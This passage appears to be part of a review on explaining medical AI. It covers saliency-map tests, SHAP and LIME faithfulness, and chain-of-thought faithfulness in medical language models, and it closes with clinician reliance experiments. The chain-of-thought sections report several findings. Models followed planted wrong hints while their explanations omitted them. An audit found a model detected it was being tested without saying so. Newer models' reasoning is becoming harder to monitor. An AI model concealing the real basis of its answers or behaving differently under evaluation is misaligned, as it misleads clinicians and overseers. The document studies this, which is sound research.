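Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. In one test, they replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and made new maps at each stage. In another, they trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses,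 the maps could not be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed when the network did. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, failed because its maps looked almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and a person judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a genuine one. An edge detector, which uses no model, produced pictures much like some of the saliency maps.

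A method that fails the test may still be sound. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result depends on the images used. When each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a method works, since a map can change with the model and still miss the feature that mattered most.

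### Do heat maps mark the disease?

Some clinical practices already use saliency maps for quality assurance, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time*. Staff can use a map to check whether the software relied on the right part of the image. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested how well the maps pick out that part. They trained networks to detect ten findings on chest X-rays and made saliency maps with seven methods. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard, and three others outlined the findings separately to show how closely human experts match it.

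Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, but all seven were significantly worse than the radiologists. Averaged over the ten findings, Grad-CAM's overlap with the standard was about a quarter lower than the radiologists', and its hottest point fell inside the outlined area nearly 30% less often. The gap was widest for small findings and those with complicated shapes. This may be partly because Grad-CAM stretched a coarse grid of 14 by 14 cells over an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, so each cell covered a patch about 140 pixels across.

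A poor map is hard to interpret. The networks were very good at detecting support devices such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUROC of about 0.97, but the hottest point on the map lay on the device only about 36% of the time. The networks may have relied on something other than the device, as the maps indicated, or they may have relied on the device and the maps were wrong. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Good agreement with radiologists is also ambiguous, because a method that highlighted anything unusual in an X-ray would often agree with them while revealing nothing about the model.

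Results also vary by task. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, a 2026 study of 912 CT images, Grad-CAM's average overlap with radiologists' outlines was 0.72, where 1 would be a perfect match. The hottest point on its heatmap was in the right place 91% of the time. The few lesions it missed were mostly faint or less than 3 mm across.

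Many researchers ask only whether a heat map looks sensible. Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a model that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, and found that 95% at least partly matched the expected region. Doctors need to know whether the maps look any less convincing when the model is wrong, but the review doesn't show this because all 100 maps came from X-rays that the model had classified correctly.

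*Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 371 studies that used explainable AI on cancer scans. The explanations were post hoc in 305 of the studies, and only 193 studies checked their explanations. Of those, 104 relied on the opinion of experts or users, 74 combined several kinds of check, and just 10 relied on quantitative measures. Expert opinion is a good test of whether an explanation makes medical sense but a poor test of whether it shows what the model did, because a faithful explanation of a model that uses a shortcut should make no medical sense.

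### When methods disagree

Different methods can give different explanations of the same output. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of software that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays, compared two heat-map methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI. They generally highlighted similar regions but sometimes differed in how much of the image they marked and how strongly. A doctor who sees only one map would not know that the other differs.

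Researchers can compare explanation methods without asking experts which explanations look right. They remove the inputs an explanation ranks as important and measure how far the prediction falls. Removing the inputs it ranks as unimportant should make little difference. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, ran this test on American hospital records. They trained three kinds of network on each of three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. They scored six explanation methods against random highlighting of inputs, using about 1,000 samples per task.

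| Method | How it works | Beat random highlighting |
|---|---|---|
| Chefer | Combines gradients with attention, the weights a network gives to parts of the record | 6 of 6 |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up gradients between a reference input and the patient's record | 9 of 9 |
| SHAP | Averages each input's effect over many subsets | 9 of 9 |
| GIM | Corrects gradients for the way attention layers compensate for changes | 7 of 9 |
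| DeepLIFT | Traces differences from a reference input back through the layers | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | Fits a weighted sum to altered copies | 6 of 9 |

The Chefer method works only on networks with attention, so it has six results. It beat integrated gradients in four of them, and integrated gradients beat LIME in all nine comparisons. These results contradict the view that after-the-fact explanations match a model only by luck. They also show that a hospital could buy a product whose explanations are less faithful than random highlighting, and nobody would notice by looking at the explanations.

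LIME might have scored better with more altered copies of each patient's record. Fan and colleagues used 200 per patient, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one of their own examples. Even with these settings, Fan and colleagues estimated that explaining all 137,778 predictions in the mortality data would take 64 hours with LIME and 300 hours with SHAP. That is a serious obstacle to auditing a whole hospital, but explaining one patient's prediction would take about two seconds with LIME and eight with SHAP.

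LIME did better on short texts. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) describes tests on a small language model, including one where it judged from a written description whether a patient had an emergency. LIME and two versions of SHAP identified influential words more faithfully than random selection. When the researchers kept only the top-ranked words, the model gave a higher probability of an emergency than it had for the full description, because the neutral sentences had been lowering it.

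Beating random highlighting is a low standard, though. Removal tests are also flawed, because a record without its main laboratory results may be unlike anything in the training data, and the prediction may fall partly because the record is unusual.

A stricter test is to change a feature and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a test on 116 internal features of a general language model, each of which the researchers could increase directly. SHAP's ranking of the features correlated only weakly with the size of their effects (about 0.26 to 0.28) and was not significantly related to whether a feature pushed the output up or down. SHAP may do better on inputs such as a patient's age and blood pressure. But a doctor needs the direction even more than the size, because a finding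 that lowers risk calls for a different response from one that raises it.

### Reading causes into attributions

Even a completely faithful explanation can mislead. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) argues that people find it hard not to read explanations as statements about causes. If the explanation fits what a doctor already believes about the disease, confirmation bias may lead her to trust the model too much. If it conflicts with her knowledge, she may reject a good model. The paper concludes that trust should rest on validation and on impact studies.

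A simulation by Carriero and colleagues shows how a doctor could wrongly reject a model. Their model of kidney disease risk was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.80. In the simulated population, old age caused kidney disease, yet SHAP linked old age to a lower predicted risk because the model was trained only on hospital patients. Older people go into hospital for many reasons, while the younger people there were more likely to have kidney disease. The pattern was true of those patients, so a doctor who rejected the model because of it would have lost accurate predictions. Smoking also caused kidney disease in the simulation, by raising blood pressure, but SHAP ranked it as the least important input because it added little to the prediction once the model included high blood pressure. A patient who saw the ranking might conclude that smoking was harmless.

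The age pattern resembles the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records. Yet a hospital could safely use the kidney model to help diagnose patients like those in the data, but could not safely use the pneumonia model to decide whom to send home. A doctor cannot use a feature attribution to distinguish the two cases without knowing how patients got into the data and what the hospital will do with the prediction.

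This is a good argument against showing doctors a list of influential inputs without training them to read it. It does not favour black boxes over fully transparent models, because people can misread a transparent model in the same way. The asthma pattern also showed that looking inside a model is still necessary even when it has been validated.

### Are approximations good enough?

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate the model but deny that this makes them useless. They quote the philosopher Andrés Páez, who points out that idealisations and simulations help scientists understand the world although they are literally false. On this view, an explanation gives a doctor functional understanding if it helps her predict how changing the inputs will change the output. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations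 had this effect, and another in which radiologists were more accurate with saliency maps.

Their standard is the right one, because a doctor who can predict when a model's output will change knows something useful about the model, however it works inside. But some explanations don't meet that standard. In the example of the two scores, subtracting the credit for fever gives the wrong prediction under both A and B. A doctor who looks at a heat map also usually can't estimate how much its omissions matter, whereas a scientist who ignores friction knows what she has left out and can estimate its effect. Ribeiro and colleagues propose showing users how well LIME fits the model near each patient, which would give doctors such an estimate, at least for LIME.

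Hatherley and colleagues suggest other safeguards. Developers can combine several explanations, which should reduce errors due to chance, such as those from LIME's sampling, but would not remove errors that all the methods share. Hospitals can also tell doctors how the company designed and tested the system and where it tends to fail. That information would help a doctor decide how far to trust the system, with or without an explanation of the individual result.

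Hatherley and colleagues also claim that explanations can help doctors justify their decisions, but they concede that a reason can justify a decision without being a reliable guide to action. For example, a manager might say she is rejecting a proposal because there is no money for it, when her real worry is what it would do to her own job. The lack of money is still a good reason to reject the proposal, but finding the money would not change her decision.

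The same problem can arise on a hospital ward. Suppose software attributes a patient's high sepsis risk to their lactate level, and a repeat test shows that the laboratory had mixed up the samples. When staff enter the correct, lower result, the predicted risk should fall if the attribution was faithful, but otherwise it may stay high for a reason nobody has examined.

The doctor can find out by entering the correct value and running the model again. Babic and colleagues recommend letting users rerun models this way, with different or additional inputs. This test would immediately distinguish score A from score B. The result is faithful because it comes from the model itself, but it covers only the changes somebody thinks to try. It also shows how a change would affect the score, which may differ from how it would affect the patient, as with insulin in the simulated kidney patients.

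## Do the reasons written by medical language models count as explanations?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can give a diagnosis and reasons for it in fluent English. It can even give the medical reason for lowering a dose of digitalis, which the program Swartout studied could not do. This seems to settle the dispute over black boxes, since the doctor no longer has to interpret a heat map or a column of numbers.

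Swartout's second program recorded the reasons his adviser program actually used. A language model, however, produces its reasons the same way it produces its diagnosis, by repeatedly calculating which piece of text is likely to come next. That procedure doesn't guarantee that the reasons describe what led to the diagnosis.

### Chains of thought, justifications and citations

A chain of thought is text that the model generates before its answer. It then calculates the answer from the question and the chain together, so the chain can influence the answer. A justification comes after the answer and cannot have influenced it. If q is the question, c the chain, a the answer and j the justification, the order is:

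- Chain of thought: q → c → a, with the answer drawn from P(a | q, c)
- Justification: q → a → j, with the justification drawn from P(j | q, a)

When the answer is wrong, the justification is just text that is likely to follow that wrong answer. A chain of thought is more promising because it comes before the answer, but that doesn't prove it affects the answer. Changing the chain's contents may barely change the probability of each possible answer.

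Users often don't see a model's chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that many products hide it, show a summary written by a smaller model, or display only a label such as "analysing". A doctor who thinks she is reading the model's reasoning may be reading another model's summary of it.

A citation gives the reader a source to open, such as a guideline, a trial or a line in the patient's record, but it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A doctor can check whether a guideline supports a treatment without knowing whether the model used that guideline to choose it.

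### Planting a hint

Nobody can tell from the text alone whether a chain of thought is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons produced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of grading schemes, calls faithfulness the clearest gap in those schemes. A checklist can confirm that the reasons are complete and correct, but researchers have to change something and run the model again to test whether they are faithful.

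One way to test whether a model's explanation reports what influenced its answer is to plant a hint. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. They then repeated the questions with an added hint naming a wrong option, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the hint.

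| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option named in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Explanations that mentioned the hint | Almost none | 51% | Almost none |

A doctor reading most of these explanations would have seen medical arguments for a wrong answer, with no sign of where the answer came from. Claude acknowledged the hint more openly, but this did not make it less likely to follow it. The test probably exaggerates how easily a model goes wrong in practice, because the hint was blunt and models are trained to do as users ask. Still, hospital notes also contain hints, and a referral letter that names a suspected disease could have a similar effect.

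Researchers disagree about whether failing to mention the hint proves that an explanation is unfaithful. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites a reply arguing that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. An explanation can be incomplete and still describe steps that affected the answer. But in this experiment, most of the wrong answers appeared only when the hint was added, so an explanation that doesn't mention it omits the main cause.

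Afolabi and colleagues also had the models quote the part of the question that each reasoning step relied on. When they hid these passages one at a time, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. This is weaker evidence of rationalisation than it seems, because exam questions usually contain several clues to the same diagnosis, and a good physician could also manage without one. Hiding passages corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, which the team took as a further sign of rationalisation. But ChatGPT-5 had only eight wrong answers to correct, and overall accuracy fell slightly for all three models.

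### Changing the patient

A second kind of test changes a fact about the patient. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), Katie Matton and colleagues measured how much each fact in an exam question affected a model's answers and compared this with how often the model's explanations mentioned that fact. In one question, the patient's mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, at 0.32 on their scale. The model's explanations never mentioned it, but almost always mentioned the patient's vital signs and refusal of further treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less.

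Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, ran the largest of these medical tests, with 14 models, four sets of questions and about 364,000 altered runs. They swapped a patient's age or sex, changed "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or replaced "mild" with "severe". In one example, they changed a question about preventing acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form. The chain of thought from Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was still about acute mountain sickness, and the answer stayed the same.

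Across the 11 models with readable chains of reasoning, the chain mentioned the new detail in only 10.5% of cases. In 72.9%, the chain ignored the change and the answer stayed the same. Keeping the answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians who reviewed 197 of the altered questions agreed that the original answer was clearly wrong in none of them. The chain was still at fault, because a doctor would expect it to address a change such as the disappearance of a fever.

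The remaining cases, about one in six, are more worrying because the answer changed although the chain did not mention the new detail. Some of these changes are probably instability, since the models changed their answers about as often after harmless edits. The clinicians also looked at 75 changed answers, and both judged 10 of them harmful. In one, a model downgraded a patient with signs of sepsis to non-urgent after a change of age or sex.

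Xu and colleagues then damaged the chains of thought themselves by cutting them short, deleting or reordering steps, or replacing a decisive word, and had the models continue from there. Accuracy hardly changed, but the models could still see the question, so they could recover from a damaged chain by working out the answer again. In nine of the models, asking for a chain of thought also gave no better results than asking for the answer alone.

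The team calls such chains "decorative", meaning that they do not cause the answer. This is a weaker criticism than calling them unfaithful, which would mean that they misdescribe what did cause the answer. A decorative chain may still help a reader check the answer. The team had not stored the chains for the three commercial models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Most of the models were also small and already old by 2026, and a stronger model working on a problem that it can't answer from memory may depend on its chain much more.

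A model's accuracy doesn't show that its explanations are faithful either. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that explanations for correct answers were often less faithful than those for incorrect ones. It compares the models to a student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well on the exam and can recite sensible reasons afterwards, but will misdiagnose patients whose confusion has another cause.

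### Do written reasons encourage deference?

Lack and colleagues argue that showing a chain of thought can do harm even when the answer is good. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption" make software look like a person deliberating. In their view, a user is likely to defer to the software if she also believes it knows more than she does. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since people don't defer to everyone who can think. A user who defers may let the software's judgment replace her own instead of weighing it as one more piece of evidence. In an earlier study they cite, some participants who saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts concluded that "the model must know something I don't".

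They also warn that fluent reasons encourage people to generalise too far. A doctor who has seen a system detect pneumonia well may assume it is good at diagnosis in general. Like London, they would base trust on well-designed clinical studies. They accept that chains of thought can make answers more accurate, but want developers and users to stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers.

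Their paper makes an argument and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence concerns other kinds of explanation, and they acknowledge that the effect depends on the user and the task. Experiments that show clinicians language-model explanations test the claim better. The recommendation also goes further than the argument requires. A product could drop the first-person narration and still show the facts about the patient and the sources that support the answer. A doctor can use these regardless of how the model reached the answer.

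### Judging the reasons on their merits

Suppose a model advises against ibuprofen, citing a doubling of the patient's creatinine since Monday and a guideline that warns against the drug when kidneys are failing. The doctor can check the laboratory results and the guideline. If both are as described, she has a good reason to withhold ibuprofen, even if the model reached its advice in some other way. Doctors treat a consultant's argument similarly. If the findings she lists support her diagnosis, her colleagues don't ask whether those findings first made her suspect the disease.

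This is the best defence of written reasons, and it gives language models an advantage over saliency maps and SHAP values, which contain no argument to check. It works best when the conclusion follows from facts in the record and published guidance, and less well for a risk estimate that combines dozens of weak signals, because no short argument leads to the number.

A serious weakness of this defence is that a doctor can check only the reasons she is given. In the Claude 3.5 Sonnet example, she could have confirmed the vital signs and the refusal of treatment and found nothing wrong. If somebody had recorded the patient's mental status incorrectly, the explanation would not have prompted her to check it. The explanation also would not show her a disease that the model failed to consider. A study reported in HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026)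 found that models were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but worse at the differential, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study, published the same month, as a sign of progress on differential diagnosis, so this weakness may be shrinking.

Checking also takes time and knowledge. When Google puts an AI summary above its search results, fewer than 1% of users click through to the sources, according to a study that Lack and colleagues cite. Doctors may be more careful, but busy ones are also tempted to skip the sources. Checking is harder for patients. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 real health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models, while the laypeople rated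 all three about equally well.

A real citation can still support bad advice if the source is bad. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, took questions about real clinical trials and replaced the treatments with substitutes ranging from made-up words to toxic substances. Leading models overwhelmingly accepted the altered evidence and gave confident answers without a warning. A reader who checked only whether those answers followed from the evidence, and not whether the trial was believable, would have approved them.

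### What refusing an accurate system could cost

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, software that has language models play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses, debate them and agree on one. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. In each exercise, a doctor or the software asks questions, orders tests and decides when to commit to a diagnosis, while another language model gives out information from the case file on request.

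Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of these cases correctly, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%. If those differences carried over to real patients, a hospital that rejected the system because nobody could show its reasons were faithful would make 47 fewer correct diagnoses in every 100 very hard cases, and 33 fewer in every 100 emergency cases. Both differences are much larger than the difference of five in London's example of a "lethal prejudice".

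The benchmark results may not carry over to practice. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients. Park (2026), in the Korean news outlet iNews24, relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams, not lone generalists, normally handle cases this hard. Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston to study the system on real patients. By London's standard, the present results justify that study but not yet routine use.

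Doubts about a medical language model's written reasons don't justify refusing to use it. A doctor can often test a diagnosis directly, for example by ordering a culture for a rare infection, and the result doesn't depend on why the model suggested the diagnosis. It matters more that the written reasons reflect how the model reached its answer when no such test exists or treatment can't wait for one. If the Boston study shows that patients benefit, a hospital could adopt the system on that evidence and tell its doctors to treat the accompanying text as an argument to check rather than a record of how the system works.

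### Reading the model's internal activity

Researchers have also tried to get explanations from a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. One copy of the model turns a set of activations into a written description. A second copy tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone, and the two are trained together to make the rebuilt activations match the originals. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had detected it was being tested, although its output didn't mention this.

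A similar tool might one day reveal that a medical model had detected a planted hint or a patient's mental status. But the tool's training does not directly reward faithful descriptions, and the descriptions are also text from a language model. As with the attention heads in the chest X-ray model, researchers would still have to change the detail and see whether the diagnosis changed.

Researchers are not close to a full account of how these models work. Jack Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from that goal to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. His *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports progress in translating activations into text, but says that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic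 Vision for Interpretability*.

Written reasoning may be becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought harder to monitor than those of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better models therefore won't necessarily give doctors more faithful reasons. A hospital can't read a commercial model's activations without the developer's help. It could read an open model's activations itself, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released their tools for several open models.

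## Do explanations help clinicians decide better?

Since 2023, several teams have tested whether explanations help clinicians rely on AI appropriately, as Hatherley and colleagues expect, or give them false assurance, as Babic and colleagues expect. If explanations gave false assurance, doctors would follow the AI more often even when it was wrong.

### How to test an explanation

A good experiment compares clinicians working alone, clinicians who see the AI's output, and clinicians who see the output and an explanation. Without the second group, researchers may credit the explanation with a benefit that came from the output. This matters because the evidence that AI assistance helps is much more consistent than the evidence that explanations do. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of published studies, 76 of the 87 studies that compared people alone with people using AI reported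 positive outcomes. Explanations and displays of uncertainty had both positive and negative effects.

The experiment also has to include cases where the AI is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but the researchers used only correct advice. When the advice is always correct, anything that makes doctors follow it more often will also make them more accurate.

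In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) measure appropriate reliance for tasks where the answer is a number. They compare the clinician's first estimate and the model's estimate with the truth. Reliance is appropriate if the clinician relies on the model when its estimate is closer to the truth than their own, and not when it is further away. Ignoring a better estimate is under-reliance, and adopting a worse one is over-reliance. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, researchers can more simply report the share of correct outputs that clinicians followed and the share of wrong outputs that they overruled.

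Many researchers instead ask clinicians whether they like or trust an explanation. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, showed 15 German heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff three explanations of one patient's predicted risk of worsening heart failure. Most preferred SHAP because its chart was easy to read. This is useful to a designer, but nobody in the study had to make a treatment decision. People may also report trust that the explanation doesn't justify. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which explanations that gave no insight into a recommendation produced about as much reported trust as real ones.

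*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) compared doctors' opinions of explanations with their behaviour. On a computer, 86 intensive care doctors each reviewed 16 patients with sepsis and chose doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. For some patients the doctors had no advice. For others they saw what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or the AI's suggested doses with the inputs that had most influenced them.

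The AI's suggestion alone shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour, and the suggestion with an explanation shifted it by 85. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. A hospital would therefore learn little about how its doctors would prescribe with a product from how much they liked its explanations. The experiment can't show whether prescriptions improved, because nobody knows the right doses for such patients.

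### When the AI is wrong

Specialists are also prone to automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The early correct suggestions may have made the radiologists unusually trusting, but hospital staff could come to trust a product just as much if it is usually right.

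Defenders of explanations expect them to protect doctors in this situation. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). According to The Hospitalist, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. About half saw only the AI's predictions, and the others also saw explanations based on the patient's images.

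In one study, clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model and explanations than without AI. Predictions from models built to be systematically biased made them 11.3 points less accurate, and explanations did not prevent the harm.

The explanations in this experiment did reveal the fault. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations explicitly highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians only had to notice that bone density is no reason to diagnose a lung disease, and then discount the prediction. More faithful explanations would not have solved this problem. The result is strong evidence against relying on bedside explanations to catch a biased model, but it doesn't show whether clinicians trained to read such images would do better.

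### Heat maps for radiologists

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024). In this study, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, 7 of which showed at least one. All the radiologists saw an AI score from 0 to 100 for each X-ray, and about half, chosen at random, also saw a heat map. The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of a radiologist's accuracy on X-rays with lesions and accuracy on X-rays without them. It was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the heat map as well, a gain of 4.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3).

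Both groups found 90.4% of the X-rays with lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists with the score alone wrongly reported a lesion in about 14 of the 43 clear X-rays, compared with about 10 for those with heat maps. Fewer false alarms would spare healthy people unnecessary CT scans.

Hatherley and colleagues base part of their defence of explanations on the study by Senoner and colleagues. They quote its conclusion that experts with explanations were more likely to follow correct predictions and more likely to overrule wrong ones. But the finding about overruling wrong predictions held in only one of the study's two experiments, in which 48 factory workers at Siemens inspected circuit boards.

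| | Score alone | Score and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Factory workers: correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% |
| Factory workers: wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% |
| Radiologists: correct outputs followed | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Radiologists: wrong outputs overruled | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Haas and colleagues take the radiologists' figures as a sign that transparency may encourage over-reliance. The evidence is thin, because the AI's accuracy implies that it was wrong on only 5 of the 50 X-rays. It missed two with lesions and raised three false alarms. There is also a plausible reason why heat maps helped the factory workers more. A worker can see whether a highlighted component is the right one. A radiologist can likewise dismiss a false alarm by looking at the highlighted spot, but a heat map does little to help her find a lesion that the model missed.

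The software alone had a balanced accuracy of 82.2%. Radiologists who saw only its score did slightly worse than if they had always accepted its answer, and those with heat maps did slightly better. Much of the heat maps' benefit came from making radiologists more likely to accept correct outputs. This effect is useful when the model is accurate but would do harm if the model were often wrong.

### Explanations in words

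Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to diagnose skin diseases from 12 photographs. One of four groups saw only the AI's prediction and how confident it was. Each of the other three also saw a heat map, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can process images.

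Without AI, the physicians' first answer was correct 11.5% of the time. The bare prediction raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. Zewe's article for MIT, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, correctly reported that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference between the prediction and the written explanation was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The 95% confidence interval runs from about 21 points worse with the written explanation to 4 points better. The experiment doesn't support the claim that written explanations help physicians, nor does it show that they cause harm. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was also not significant in the version of the study that *Nature Medicine* published in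 August 2026.

Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, but the physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could not drop much. The team also tested 623 members of the public on an easier task, telling melanoma from a harmless mole. They were right 69.7% of the time without AI, so their accuracy could drop much more. A wrong prediction lowered it by 14.6 points when shown alone and by 21.1 points when shown with a written explanation.

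These two groups did different tasks, so the researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did. This supports the idea that expertise protects against wrong advice, but it doesn't show how well physicians would resist wrong advice about diseases they usually recognise.

One clear benefit of written explanations was that physicians' confidence better reflected their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written explanation, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows she is unsure can order a biopsy or ask a dermatologist, but an experiment that counts only correct diagnoses doesn't measure the value of doing so.

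Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found a more favourable result in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked alone, while the others received advice from GPT-4 as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

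Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. But GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it didn't, and that 5-point gap could account for much of the 7.2-point difference. To allow for this, Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, and radiologists who saw the reasoning still did better. They also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format. There the reasoning had no significant effect, though this left fewer cases in which it could have made a difference.

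When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw its reasoning adopted the diagnosis about 30% of the time, about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. So the reasoning did not make them noticeably more likely to accept an error, as Lack and colleagues might have predicted. The radiologists were also about as likely to accept a diagnosis with a faulty explanation as one with a sound explanation. This weakens the proposal that doctors should treat a language model's reasons as an argument to check, because these radiologists seem to have judged the diagnosis more than the argument.

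### Some clinicians improve and others get worse

Nicolson and colleagues asked ten clinicians, nine of them sonographers, to estimate the age of a fetus from each of 65 ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation too. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of scans from the model's training data, much as a clinician might say that a fetus looks like a 30-week one she has seen before.

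The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when the explanation was added. Neither the second fall nor the rise in appropriate reliance, from 65.8% to 69.2%, was significant. The clinicians became slightly more confident in their answers but did not trust the model more. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most of them would have done better by copying its estimates.

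Individual clinicians differed widely from these averages. One agreed with the model 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Some made larger errors with explanations than without them. Age, experience and earlier opinions about AI did not predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to improve more, unlike the intensive care doctors, whose ratings did not match their behaviour. With only ten participants, this is weak evidence that clinicians can tell when an explanation is helping them.

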